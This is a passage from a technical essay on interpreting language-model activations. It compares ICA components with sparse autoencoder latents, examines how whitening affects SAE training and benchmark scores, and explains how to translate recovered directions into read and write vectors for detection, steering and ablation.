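With a million tokens, normalisation raised the number of accepted layers from 2 to 8 under the strict rule and from 6 to 10 under the softer one. The full recipe also needed 21.5% fewer iterations than the strict rule on raw activations. With 100,000 tokens, however, raw and normalised activations did equally well, and raw activations did much better than with a million.

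This comparison measures convergence, not the quality of the directions, and FastICA can converge quickly on meaningless ones. With only 1,000 tokens in 768 dimensions, directions that spike on a single token should score higher on FastICA's objective than many real features, yet nine layers passed the strict rule, more than with a million tokens. Liu and Han show that their normalised components are useful, but they don't compare them with components from raw activations, so it remains unknown whether normalisation makes the components better or only easier to compute. Normalisation also discards each activation's length, which could matter for some features.

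Halving the number of components carries the risks of dimension reduction described above, because whitening to fewer dimensions keeps only those with the most variance. This may have affected Gemma 2 2B considerably. Its activations have 2,304 dimensions, but the 47 residual-stream components that Liu and Han sampled at random for inspection all have index numbers of 890 or lower. Most of its layers were probably fitted with 1,152 components or fewer.

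### What the components respond to

Liu and Han compared the excess kurtosis of scores along ICA directions, the decoder directions of public SAEs, and 32,768 random directions per layer. In all three models, scores were close to Gaussian along random directions, clearly less so along SAE directions, and least Gaussian along ICA directions.

ICA optimises non-Gaussianity, so the fact that it ranks highest mainly confirms that the optimisation worked. The comparison also favours ICA because it uses the vectors that compute ICA's scores, but for SAEs it uses the decoder vectors, which don't determine when a latent activates. The SAE result is more interesting because SAE training doesn't directly reward kurtosis. It suggests that sparse reconstruction and non-Gaussianity lead to related directions.

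Variable activation length would give every direction heavy tails, so it is also mildly reassuring that the random directions were close to Gaussian. But Liu and Han measured these directions before whitening, when high-variance directions dominate a random mixture. Their test could therefore miss heavy tails in the many low-variance directions.

To find out whether people can understand the components, Liu and Han sampled 50 settled components from each model, including some from the token embeddings. For each one, an annotator looked at the highest-scoring texts for its dominant sign, proposed a label, and wrote sentences that should and shouldn't activate it. For example, a GPT-2 component labelled "gaming language" scored 21.5 on a sentence about a team's strategy for fighting a dragon and 0.2 on a similar sentence about dinner guests.

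Of the 150 components, 127 received a label with high confidence, 8 with medium confidence and 7 with low confidence, while the other 8 remained unclear. A second annotator tested the 127 high-confidence labels with new sentences and found 121 supported, 6 partly supported and none wrong, though this annotator had seen the original labels. The audit shows that most ICA components are understandable, but it can't show whether they are more understandable than SAE latents or random directions, because nobody labelled those in the same way.

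In Liu and Han's full list of audited components, failures are much more common among the nearly Gaussian ones. Of the ten components with an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less, one has a high-confidence label, three have low-confidence labels and six are unclear. Of the other 140, 126 have high-confidence labels. A likely reason is that a full-size ICA fit returns as many axes as there are dimensions, even if the data contain fewer isolated features. Once the fit has found the non-Gaussian directions, the remaining axes are nearly arbitrary. An analyst should therefore sort components by kurtosis and distrust those with the lowest values.

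Most of the audited components have an excess kurtosis well above the 0.4 that a typical feature reached in the superposition example. So the features in these models can't be mixed as evenly as they were in that example. At least some must be strong enough, or separate enough from the others, to dominate a direction of their own.

Selecting components by high kurtosis introduces its own bias, because the components with the highest kurtosis are mostly detectors for single words and symbols. Liu and Han measured how many tokens of preceding text a component needs before it responds as it does with the full context. Components with higher kurtosis generally needed fewer tokens, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. A GPT-2 component for the word "after" has an excess kurtosis of 298 and needs only the word itself. A Gemma component that responds when a text refers back to one of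 two recently introduced alternatives has an excess kurtosis of 9.8 and needs more than eight tokens on average.

A single token usually activates several components. Liu and Han wrote a paragraph with four uses of "bank", two about money and two about a riverside. All four are identical in GPT-2's embeddings. At layer 8, the strongest component for "sitting on the grassy bank" is one for water, but a financial component is among the top three. The last riverside use still activates some financial components in the later layers. The words that make its meaning clear come after it, and GPT-2 can only use earlier text, which mentions the financial sense.

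### Comparison with SAEs on practical tasks

Liu and Han also tested ICA on two tasks from SAEBench, a collection of standard tests for SAEs. They split each ICA component into two features, one for its positive scores and one for its negative scores, because SAE latents are never negative.

Sparse probing measures how well a simple classifier can recognise a property of a text, such as its topic, from only the few features that differ most between positive and negative examples. Averaged over eight datasets and two layers per model, ICA was competitive with public SAEs that have many times more features. It consistently outperformed PCA and ITDA, a sparse-coding method that needs little training. On one Gemma layer, it also outperformed SAEs with smaller dictionaries.

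The comparison with PCA is the most informative about the rotation. When ICA keeps all the dimensions, it has the same information as PCA, so a classifier that could use every component would do equally well with either. ICA does better with a few components because of how it distributes that information, as in the word embeddings.

The other task, targeted probe perturbation, starts with a classifier for each topic. The experimenter sets the features most associated with one topic to zero and checks whether only that topic's classifier is affected. ICA did better than the SAEs after removing a small or medium number of features, but its side effects grew when 500 were removed. Liu and Han attribute this to the size of the basis. In GPT-2, 500 is about a third of the 1,536 one-sided ICA features, but 3% of the latents in an SAE with 16,384. They also caution that the results can depend on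 the benchmark's settings.

ICA and SAEs find some of the same directions. For each ICA component, Liu and Han found the SAE decoder direction with the highest absolute cosine similarity. The table gives the examples with the lowest, median and highest similarity among the audited components of each model.

| Model | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
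| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

Some similarity would arise by chance because an SAE has so many directions. For random directions, the best match would typically be around 0.15 with 32,768 latents in GPT-2's 768 dimensions and around 0.08 with 16,384 latents in Gemma's 2,304. The median matches are far above this, while the lowest are no better than chance. In all the median and highest examples, the matching SAE latent was active on the text that activates the component most, but it was inactive on that text in all the lowest examples.

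Even when an ICA component closely matches an SAE latent, the two can be active on different tokens. In a sentence about withdrawing money, the strongest SAE latents mostly peaked on one word or a short phrase, whereas an ICA component for finance stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". SAE training penalises or limits activity on every token, and ICA does not. An analyst looking for the exact word that triggers a feature may therefore prefer an SAE, while one following a topic through a sentence may prefer ICA.

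## Whitening before sparse dictionary learning

ICA can restrict its search to perpendicular axes only because whitening makes independent features perpendicular. An SAE's decoder directions can lie at any angle, so it doesn't need whitening for this purpose. Whitening can still change the dictionary it learns. The effect depends largely on whether the analyst measures reconstruction error before or after undoing the whitening.

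### Whitening in sparse coding of images

Whitening before sparse dictionary learning comes from models of vision. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) looked for a dictionary of small image patterns that could produce any patch of a natural photograph by adding a few of them together. They trained 192 patterns on 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten landscape photographs. Most of the learned patterns were small, oriented edges, each at a particular scale, much like the patterns that excite simple cells in the visual cortex of mammals.

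In natural photographs, gradual changes in brightness have much more variance than fine detail. The amplitude at spatial frequency f is roughly proportional to 1/f. Before training, Olshausen and Field therefore multiplied each frequency by

R(f) = f · exp(−(f/200)⁴)

where f is in cycles per picture. The factor f does the whitening. They included it because a squared error would otherwise give most of the weight to low frequencies. The exponential factor removes the highest frequencies, where the rectangular pixel grid creates artefacts. At 100 cycles per picture, the filter keeps 94% of the fully whitened amplitude. At 256 cycles, the finest horizontal detail that a 512-pixel image can hold, it keeps only 7%. The filter therefore whitens most of the spectrum but suppresses the directions with the least variance, much as adding ε to the eigenvalues does.

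SAE training usually sets the scale by fixing the length of each decoder column at one. Olshausen and Field's *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (1996) instead adjusted the length of each dictionary element until all the strengths had equal variance, which is also ICA's convention. On whitened data, the two conventions agree if there are as many uncorrelated features as dimensions. A feature's whitened length is then one divided by the standard deviation of its strength, so a latent with a unit-length column has a standard deviation of one.

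These early dictionaries were small by current standards. One had 192 elements for 256 pixels, and another had 144 for 144 pixels. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) focused on dictionaries with more elements than the data have effective dimensions. The elements then overlap and sparse coding selects among them, so their strengths are no longer a linear function of the input. SAEs on language models also use such dictionaries, often with dozens of latents per dimension.

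Coates, Lee and Ng (2011), in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, compared several learning methods with and without whitening. They took 6 × 6 colour patches, which have 108 dimensions, from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They subtracted each patch's own mean, scaled the patch to a standard deviation of one, and in some runs then applied ZCA whitening. After training up to 1,600 features on the patches, they tested how accurately a linear classifier could use those features to recognise the object in each photograph.

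Coates and colleagues found that whitening was crucial for K-means and Gaussian mixtures, two clustering methods, because both implementations ignored correlations between coordinates. They call its effect on sparse autoencoders "somewhat ambiguous". A related network, the sparse restricted Boltzmann machine, benefited clearly with 100 features but not with more. They describe whitening in their introduction as uniformly better for all the methods, but their comparison doesn't support this for autoencoders.

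The final test accuracies all come from whitened data:

| Learner | Features | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 1,600 | 73.4% |
| Sparse restricted Boltzmann machine | 1,600 | 72.4% |
| K-means, one active cluster per patch | 1,600 | 68.6% |
| K-means, graded activity | 1,600 | 77.9% |
| K-means, graded activity | 4,000 | 79.6% |

A very simple learner can therefore outperform an autoencoder on whitened patches, but these figures don't show how much whitening contributed. The autoencoder also differed from a modern SAE in using sigmoid units, which are never exactly zero, and a penalty that kept their average activity low.

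### Measuring the error before or after undoing the whitening

Let y = W(x − μ) be a whitened activation, which the SAE receives as input, and let ŷ be the decoder's output. Mapping that output back gives x̂ = W⁻¹ŷ + μ. Let eᵢ be the part of the error x − x̂ along principal component i, which has variance λᵢ. The analyst can then minimise either of two errors:

whitened error = ‖y − ŷ‖² = Σ eᵢ²/λᵢ

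original error = ‖x − x̂‖² = Σ eᵢ²

When error is measured in whitened space, omitting any one of the d principal components adds the same amount of error, whatever its variance. This changes which dictionary is best. Suppose an SAE has only one latent for the two-feature example. Representing feature 1 leaves 4% of the original variance unexplained, while representing feature 2 leaves 96%, so representing feature 1 gives a much lower original error. In whitened space, either choice leaves 50% of the variance unexplained.

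Olshausen and Field used the whitened error, as did Coates and colleagues. Its main danger is that it weights directions of pure noise as heavily as all the others. FVU in whitened space isn't comparable with the usual FVU in the original space, so an analyst who trains this way should also map the reconstructions back before computing FVU.

With the original error, whitening is only a change of coordinates. The analyst can merge W into the encoder and W⁻¹ into the decoder to get an ordinary SAE with the same outputs, and any ordinary SAE can be rewritten to work on whitened inputs. Without a sparsity constraint, the lowest achievable error would therefore be the same with or without whitening. Errors in the estimated covariance also do less harm here, since they only make the whitening imperfect. With the whitened error, they would change the objective by overweighting directions whose variance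 the sample underestimates.

Even when the error stays the same, whitening changes how strongly the sparsity penalty acts on each feature, which latents TopK keeps, and where training starts.

### How whitening changes an L1 penalty

An L1 penalty depends on the size of the latents, and the size of a latent depends on the space in which its decoder column has length one. Suppose a feature with direction a is present at strength s and no other feature is on. If the SAE reconstructs it at strength t, an ordinary latent has the value t‖a‖, but a latent in whitened space has the value t‖Wa‖. With the original error, the loss is

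(s − t)²‖a‖² + λt‖Wa‖

which is lowest at

t = s − λ‖Wa‖/(2‖a‖²)

If s is below the amount subtracted from it, the feature disappears from the reconstruction. The table gives this amount for the two-feature example. The last column shows how the amount changes if feature 2 is on for only 1% of tokens, which increases the length of feature 2's whitened direction from 3.33 to 10.05.

| Training | Loss of strength, feature 1 | Loss of strength, feature 2 | Feature 2, if on for 1% of tokens |
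|---|---|---|---|
| No whitening | 0.10λ | 0.50λ | 0.50λ |
| Whitening, whitened error | 0.15λ | 0.15λ | 0.05λ |
| Whitening, original error | 0.07λ | 1.67λ | 5.03λ |

Only comparisons within a row matter, because the analyst can choose a different λ for each kind of training. Without whitening, feature 2 loses five times as much strength as feature 1. With the whitened error, both lose the same amount, though a rare feature loses less than a common one. When the analyst whitens the input but uses the original error, feature 2 loses 25 times as much as feature 1, or 75 times as much if feature 2 is rare.

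This combination therefore makes an L1 penalty favour high-variance features even more strongly than ordinary training does, because whitening increases the penalty on a weak or rare feature while reconstructing that feature still reduces the error only slightly. Whitening is usually meant to have the opposite effect. The calculation assumes that training keeps the decoder columns at unit length in whitened space. Keeping the mapped-back columns W⁻¹v at unit length instead would restore the ordinary penalty.

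### How whitening changes TopK

TopK has no sparsity penalty, but it keeps the k largest latents, so their scale still matters. When both features in the example are active on a token, their latents in an ordinary SAE are 5 and 1, so TopK with k = 1 keeps feature 1. After whitening, both latents are 3.33. If feature 2 were active on only 1% of tokens, its whitened latent would be 10.05, and TopK would keep feature 2 instead.

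This choice adds 25 to the original squared error by leaving out feature 1, whereas leaving out feature 2 would add only 1. The encoder can partly compensate by learning to lower feature 2's score when feature 1 is present, but a single linear layer can't do this freely for thousands of features. Whitened TopK SAEs should therefore respond more to rare features and reconstruct activations less accurately than unwhitened ones at the same k.

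When the error is measured in the original space, whitening has opposite effects on L1 and TopK. L1 weighs a latent's size against the error it removes, which disfavors weak features. TopK only compares latents with each other, which favors rare features because their latents are large in whitened space.

### How whitening changes training

Whitening also changes how an SAE's latents respond at the start of training. The encoder weights are initially random, so without whitening, each latent's response depends mostly on the highest-variance directions. If PC1 holds 97% of the variance, as in GPT-2, it also accounts for about 97% of the variance in a typical latent's pre-activation. Latents with the same sign on PC1 then respond to nearly the same tokens, and a TopK SAE repeatedly selects the few with the largest weights on PC1.

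On whitened activations, the correlation between two latents' pre-activations equals the cosine between their encoder rows, typically about 0.04 in 768 dimensions, so different latents respond to different tokens from the start of training. This should reduce the number of dead latents in models such as Evo1, where centering alone was not enough.

Whitening has a less clear effect on the speed of learning. Under plain gradient descent, an encoder learns to use a direction at a rate proportional to the variance along it. In the two-feature example, the rates differ by a factor of 2.28/0.057 = 40, and whitening the input makes them equal. But if the analyst uses the original error, the decoder's output passes through W⁻¹, which gives the decoder the same 40-fold imbalance that whitening removed from the encoder. Adam can undo much of this after PCA whitening, because it scales the step for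 each weight separately and each decoder weight belongs to one principal component. After ZCA whitening, each weight mixes several components, so Adam can't correct the imbalance as well.

### A simulation in two dimensions

The main study of whitening for SAEs on language models, by Sarawatula and Klindt, uses the original error. It starts with a simulation meant to show that whitening makes the search for a sparse dictionary easier.

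They generated 10,000 pairs of heavy-tailed feature strengths and mixed them with a random 2 × 2 matrix. They then tried every pair of dictionary directions on a grid of 1,024 angles per direction, or about a million dictionaries. For each dictionary, they computed two numbers:

- sparsity, the inverse of the average L1 norm of the strengths needed to represent the data
- recovery, the average absolute cosine between the dictionary directions and the true ones, after matching them in the better of the two possible orders

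Sarawatula and Klindt conclude that whitening aligns sparsity with the recovery of features, because the sparsest dictionaries were closest to the true features only after whitening.

The two-feature example helps explain how the misalignment arises. Suppose the dictionary uses the perpendicular direction (0, 1) in place of (0.6, 0.8). Representing feature 2 at strength s₂ then takes 0.8s₂ along the new direction instead of s₂ along the old one, but it also adds 0.6s₂ along (1, 0). If feature 1 has strengths of either sign and is almost never zero, this addition cancels part of its strength about as often as it adds to it. The strengths under the wrong dictionary then have a lower L1 norm.

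In the example, however, feature 1 is off on 90% of tokens. On those tokens there is nothing to cancel, so the representation of feature 2 has an L1 norm of 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 with the perpendicular dictionary and 1 with the true one. Averaged over all tokens, the L1 norm is 0.64 with the perpendicular dictionary and 0.60 with the true one, provided the bias equals the activation when no features are present. The sparsest dictionary is therefore correct even without whitening. The simulation used continuous strengths, which are rarely exactly zero, so it may exaggerate the problem for features that are usually off.

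The two-dimensional simulation also can't show what happens in superposition. Any two non-parallel directions in a plane can represent every point exactly, so there is no trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error. Whitening can also make the simulation's two features perpendicular, which it can't do for all the features in superposition. The simulation uses exhaustive search, so it doesn't test training. Sarawatula and Klindt leave measurements of gradients on high-dimensional activations to future work.

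### Experiments on Pythia and Gemma

For their main experiment, Sarawatula and Klindt trained SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The SAEs had 16,384 or 65,536 latents, which is between 7 and 85 per activation dimension. ReLU SAEs used L1 penalties of 0.012, 0.02 and 0.06, and TopK SAEs had 80 or 160 active latents per token. These settings gave 12 pairs of ReLU SAEs and 8 pairs of TopK SAEs, with one SAE in each pair trained on whitened activations. Each SAE was trained on 500 million tokens, with the same data in the same order for both SAEs in a pair. Sarawatula and Klindt estimated the whitening matrix from only 27 tokens per dimension for Pythia and 14 for Gemma, and kept it fixed.

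They evaluated the SAEs with five scores from SAEBench:

- The cross-entropy loss score measures how well the language model still predicts text when reconstructions replace its activations. A perfect reconstruction scores 1.
- Explained variance is one minus the FVU.
- Sparse probing here uses only the single best latent and averages the classifier's accuracy over 35 yes-or-no tasks.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for example data in which all the doctors are men. The experimenter sets the 20 latents most associated with gender to zero and measures how much of the bias disappears.
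- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which Liu and Han also used, here sets 20 latents to zero for each class. A higher score means more selective damage.

| Score | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss score | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Sparse probing | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
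| SCR | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| TPP | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

All the differences for ReLU SAEs are statistically significant. For TopK SAEs, the changes in SCR and TPP are not significant (p = 0.23 and 0.24), but the other three are. The p-values treat the pairs as separate observations, but all the pairs come from one layer each of two models, so the p-values are weak evidence about other models.

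Sarawatula and Klindt describe the reconstruction losses as modest, with drops of 2 to 5% in the two reconstruction scores. The losses look larger when measured by how much the gap to a perfect score widened. Unexplained variance grew by 22% for ReLU SAEs and 26% for TopK SAEs. The shortfall in the cross-entropy score more than doubled for ReLU, from 0.020 to 0.046, and more than tripled for TopK, from 0.010 to 0.032.

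They suspect that noise in low-variance directions is partly responsible, but they measured reconstruction error in the original space, where reconstructing a noisy direction reduces the error as little as it did before whitening. Noise would be a natural explanation if they had used the whitened error. For TopK SAEs, a more likely cause is that whitening changes which latents are selected on each token. Noise may still matter through the encoder, because whitening amplifies it in the encoder's input.

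The gains for ReLU SAEs are hard to interpret because the comparison doesn't control sparsity. Whitened and unwhitened SAEs used the same three values of λ, but the latents have different units in whitened space, so the same λ has a different effect. The results don't include L0 for the ReLU SAEs. Some of the improvement in SCR and TPP could therefore come from a change in the number of active latents, which adjusting λ could produce without whitening.

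Whitening raised TPP by 372% for ReLU SAEs, but from a baseline near zero. Whitened ReLU SAEs still score lower than unwhitened TopK SAEs on both TPP (0.098 against 0.141) and SCR (0.271 against 0.311). Switching from ReLU to TopK would therefore improve these two scores more than whitening would.

Sarawatula and Klindt explain TopK's smaller benefit differently. They suggest that one concept may activate several ReLU latents at different strengths and that whitening stabilises these combinations, whereas TopK cuts off the weaker latents. The experiment doesn't test this, and the missing control for sparsity is a simpler explanation.

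The result for sparse probing is stronger. Scores improved by 0.055 for TopK SAEs and by almost the same amount for ReLU SAEs. A change in sparsity can't explain the improvement, because k fixes the number of active latents in TopK SAEs. Better starting weights may be a more plausible common cause than TopK keeping more latents for rare features after whitening, since ReLU SAEs should then have behaved differently. Liu and Han's ICA components, which also come from whitened activations, did well on sparse probing too.

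### How reliable the benchmark scores are

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tests six of SAEBench's measures and recommends against using TPP or SCR at all. For each measure, it checks how much the score changes when only the random seed of the evaluation changes, whether the score improves as an SAE trains, and whether the score agrees with the ground truth on synthetic data.

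To measure the effect of the seed, Chanin evaluated the same SAE five times. It came from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and had about 65,000 latents, like some of those in the whitening experiment. The spread of the scores shows how large a difference between two SAEs must be for a single evaluation of each to detect it reliably.

To compare the scores with the truth, Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each on synthetic activations built from 16,384 known feature directions. The data include some complications of real models, such as superposition and features that occur only when a more general feature is present. The last column of the table gives the rank correlation between each score and how closely the SAE's decoder directions match the true ones. In the first column, the number of latents is how many the classifier uses or the experimenter sets to zero.

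| Score | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with recovery of true directions |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.035 | 0.48 to 0.70 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.031 | 0.65 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.086 | −0.64 |
| TPP, 10 latents | – | −0.03 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.083 | – |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.039 | 0.60 |

Evaluation noise alone probably can't explain the rise in TPP for ReLU SAEs. The increase of 0.078 is slightly below the threshold for a single pair with 50 latents, but it is an average over 12 pairs, which greatly reduces the noise. More seriously, a higher TPP may not mean a better SAE. With 10 latents, TPP has no relation to the recovery of true directions and a correlation of −0.69 with how accurately the latents activate when the true features do. With 500 latents, it tracks the true directions better, but the correlation is even stronger when the test uses features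 too rare for the SAE to have learned. With 50 or more latents, TPP also fell during the training of every SAE that Chanin tested.

SCR's correlation with the ground truth is 0.65 with 10 latents but −0.31 with 50, and Sarawatula and Klindt used 20. Even with 10, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. The 54% increase in SCR for whitened ReLU SAEs is therefore weak evidence that whitening improves them.

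The evidence from sparse probing is reasonably good. The improvement of 0.055 exceeds the threshold of 0.035 even for a single pair, and the score correlates moderately with the truth. But when Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design with three random seeds each, a different variant scored best on single-latent probing for each seed. Sarawatula and Klindt don't report repeated training runs, though their improvement is consistent enough across settings that the choice of seed is unlikely to explain it.

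Sparse probing also tests only the encoder. A latent can identify French text well and still have a decoder direction that changes several other things when added to the activations. The probe's threshold is also adjustable, so a latent isn't penalised for activating weakly on unrelated tokens. A high probing score is therefore more informative for detecting concepts than for editing the model.

A newer version of sparse probing, with 113 datasets instead of 5, is more reliable. Chanin found that it could detect differences of 0.004 with a single latent. Repeating the whitening comparison with it, at equal L0 and with several training seeds, would show much more clearly how large the benefit is. SAEBench's automated interpretation score would also be useful, because Sarawatula and Klindt didn't measure whether a description of a whitened latent predicts where it activates.

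### Replications and partial whitening

The cause of the probing result is uncertain, and no one appears to have published an independent replication. Massive activations could explain the result if whitening helped mainly by shrinking PC1, but the explained variance in the table makes this less likely. SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so if PC1 had held more than 90% of the variance in both models, the average explained variance would have been above 0.9 instead of near 0.8. Outliers could still have mattered in one of the two models. Comparing whitening with PC1 bypass on the same probing tasks could settle this.

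Partial whitening might keep some of the benefit while harming reconstruction less. One way is to divide each principal component by λᵢ^(α/2), where α is between 0 and 1. The component then has variance λᵢ^(1−α), so α = 0 changes nothing and α = 1 whitens completely. In the two-feature example, α = 0.5 reduces the ratio of the larger variance to the smaller from 40 to about 6. Adding ε, by contrast, whitens the high-variance directions almost fully and suppresses those below a cutoff.

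No published tests seem to vary α, or to vary ε systematically, for SAEs on language models. Nor does anyone seem to have compared the whitened error with the original error while keeping everything else the same. That comparison would be particularly informative for ReLU SAEs, because the choice of error determines whether an L1 penalty affects strong and weak features alike or suppresses the weak ones.

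One error weights directions by their variance and the other weights them equally, but neither accounts for which directions the language model uses. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest replacing the reconstruction error with the language model's prediction loss, computed after mapping the output back to the original activation space. This would give a low-variance direction a high weight if the model relies on it and a low weight if it contains only noise. Training would require more computation, because every step would have to run the later layers of the model. They also propose combining whitening with a step that removes noise, but they test neither idea.

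## Translating recovered directions back to the original activations

ICA and SAEs return directions in the space of the preprocessed activations, so the analyst has to translate a direction back before using it in the model itself. The correct translation depends on whether the analyst wants to detect a feature or change it.

### The read vector and the write vector

Let q be a component's unit vector in whitened space. The component's score on an activation x is

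q · W(x − μ) = (Wᵀq) · (x − μ)

so its read vector is r = Wᵀq. To raise this score by one without changing the other scores, the analyst has to move the whitened activation by q, because the other components are perpendicular to q. In the original space, this is a move by the write vector w = W⁻¹q.

Since WΣWᵀ = I, the inverse W⁻¹ equals ΣWᵀ. Therefore

w = W⁻¹q = ΣWᵀq = Σr

The write vector is the covariance matrix times the read vector. It is also the covariance between the activation and the score, so an analyst can estimate it without W by averaging (x − μ) times the score over all tokens.

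In the two-feature example, the vectors are:

| Feature | Direction | Read vector | Write vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 0) | (0.67, −0.50) | (1.50, 0) |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 4.17) | (0.18, 0.24) |

Each write vector is 0.3 times the feature direction, because ICA gives the scores a standard deviation of one and the feature strengths have a standard deviation of 0.3. Each read vector is orthogonal to the other feature's direction, so its score doesn't depend on that feature. As a result, neither read vector points along its own feature's direction, and the cosine between the two is 0.8 for both features.

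The gap can be much wider in real activations. Translating q into a write vector multiplies its coordinate along each principal component by √λ, where λ is that component's variance, and translating it into a read vector divides the coordinate by √λ. Write vectors therefore lean towards high-variance directions and read vectors towards low-variance ones. If q lies halfway between two principal components, the cosine between its read and write vectors is 0.2 when the components' variances differ by a factor of 100, and 0.02 when they differ by a factor of 10,000.

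### Detection, steering and ablation

Detecting a feature requires the read vector, and steering (adding a vector to the activations to change the model's behaviour) requires the write vector. Liu and Han use read vectors to find high-scoring texts, label components and train probes, and write vectors for interventions and for comparisons with SAE decoder directions.

Swapping the two can give badly wrong results. Suppose an analyst tries to detect feature 2 with its own direction, (0.6, 0.8). The score is 3s₁ + s₂, so a token with only feature 1 scores three times as high as a token with only feature 2. An analyst who labels the component from its top-scoring tokens would describe the wrong feature.

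Now suppose the analyst steers with a read vector. To raise feature 1's score as much as switching the feature on would, the analyst must add (3.2, −2.4). This is the shortest vector that raises the score by that amount, with length 4 compared with 5 for the true direction. But adding it is equivalent to switching feature 1 on and setting feature 2 to a strength of −3. It moves the second coordinate by ten standard deviations, to values the model never produces.

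Ablation, which removes a feature from an activation, needs both vectors: the read vector to measure how much of the feature is present, and the write vector to take it out. If y is the component's score and y₀ is its score when the feature is absent, the result is

x − (y − y₀)w

Using y₀ = 0 would set the feature to its average level, because centering moved the zero point. In the example, y₀ is −0.33 for both features.

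A common shortcut instead removes the activation's projection onto the feature's direction. For feature 2, this changes a token's activation from (5, 0) to (3.2, −2.4), even though feature 2 was already absent on that token. The shortcut is correct only when the feature's direction is perpendicular to those of all the other features.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that researchers often confuse read vectors with write vectors because both are arrays of d numbers. They cite work by Bhalla, Srinivas and others that adds the weights of linear classifiers, which are read vectors, to activations and compares the weights with steering vectors by cosine similarity. Another popular choice for steering, the difference between the mean activations of two groups of texts, behaves like a write vector.

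Read vectors and write vectors transform differently when the coordinates change. If every activation x becomes Ax + t, a write vector w becomes Aw and a read vector r becomes A⁻ᵀr, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse. Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, no rule can convert read vectors into write vectors consistently in all coordinate systems without additional information. The covariance matrix is one source of that information. Adding a read vector directly to an activation is equivalent to using the identity matrix in place of the covariance matrix.

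With more features than dimensions, no read vector can be orthogonal to all the other features. An SAE's biases and its ReLU or threshold can partly suppress the resulting interference.

### Folding preprocessing into an SAE

Centering, dataset scaling, coordinate scaling and full whitening all have the form T(x − μ), where T is an invertible matrix. For dataset scaling, T is a constant times the identity, and for whitening it is W. An SAE trained on these inputs can run directly on the original activations if the analyst changes its parameters as follows:

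| Parameter | Value for original activations |
|---|---|
| Encoder weights | W_enc T |
| Decoder weights | T⁻¹ W_dec |
| Pre-encoder and decoder bias b_pre | μ + T⁻¹ b_pre |
| Encoder bias b_enc | b_enc, unchanged |

If the SAE adds its decoder bias only at the output, the decoder bias becomes μ + T⁻¹b_dec and the encoder bias becomes b_enc − W_enc Tμ. The value of every latent is unchanged. Encoder rows become read vectors and decoder columns become write vectors, so a latent whose encoder and decoder point the same way in whitened space generally has different encoder and decoder directions in the original space.

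After whitening, the new decoder columns have unequal lengths. In the example, the decoder column of the latent for feature 2 is (0.18, 0.24), which has length 0.3. To restore unit length, the analyst divides the column by 0.3 and multiplies the encoder row, encoder bias and any threshold by 0.3. The decoder column is then (0.6, 0.8), the encoder row is (0, 1.25), and the latent's value equals the feature's strength.

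This last step is harmless for ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs but can break a TopK SAE, because latents that were equal in whitened space become 5 and 1 again, which changes which one TopK keeps. Selecting the top latents before rescaling, or leaving the columns at unequal lengths, avoids the problem. Decode Research's SAELens library avoids it for BatchTopK by saving trained SAEs in JumpReLU form, where each threshold can be rescaled with its latent.

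Per-token normalisation isn't linear, so it can't become part of the weights, and the analyst has to save each token's length. Suppose an SAE without a pre-encoder bias receives x/‖x‖. Its latents satisfy

‖x‖ z = ReLU(W_enc x + ‖x‖ b_enc)

so an equivalent SAE on the original activations would need a bias that grows with the length of each token. If û is the reconstruction of the fully preprocessed activation, the original-space reconstruction is

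‖x‖(μ + û) if the analyst normalised first and then centered

μ + ‖x − μ‖ û if the analyst centered first and then normalised

where μ is the mean at the point of centering. Liu and Han normalise first, so their write vectors lead back only to the normalised activations. Adding αw there corresponds to adding α‖x‖w to the original activation. The same α therefore produces a push 50 times as large on a token 50 times as long. An analyst who leaves out ‖x‖ will apply a push that is large for some tokens and negligible for others.

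### What a pseudoinverse can restore

After dimension reduction, W has fewer rows than columns and therefore no inverse, so the analyst uses its pseudoinverse W⁺ instead. Whitening an activation, applying W⁺ and adding back the mean recovers the activation's projection onto the principal components that the analyst kept. Along the discarded components, the result equals the mean.

If the analyst keeps only the first principal component in the two-feature example, the activation (0.6, 0.8) is reconstructed as (0.61, 0.08). The second coordinate is now close to its average, and no later calculation can recover its original value. Write vectors also lose any part that lay in the dropped directions. An intervention that replaces activations with reconstructions should therefore save the discarded part of each activation and add it back.

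A subtler error is to drop components before computing the write vectors, such as by keeping only the read vectors with high kurtosis and taking the pseudoinverse of that smaller set. In the example, the pseudoinverse of feature 2's read vector alone points along (0, 1), the read direction, instead of (0.6, 0.8), the write direction. Computing all the write vectors from the complete fit and then selecting among them avoids this error.

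Which directions the analyst drops also depends on the coordinates, because changing coordinates can turn a high-variance direction into a low-variance one. Yao and colleagues give the example of SVCCA, a method for comparing networks that drops low-variance directions and then applies canonical correlation analysis. Canonical correlation analysis gives the same result in any linear coordinate system, but it can't restore the dropped directions, so SVCCA's result can still depend on the coordinates.

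### Cosines and nearest neighbours depend on coordinates

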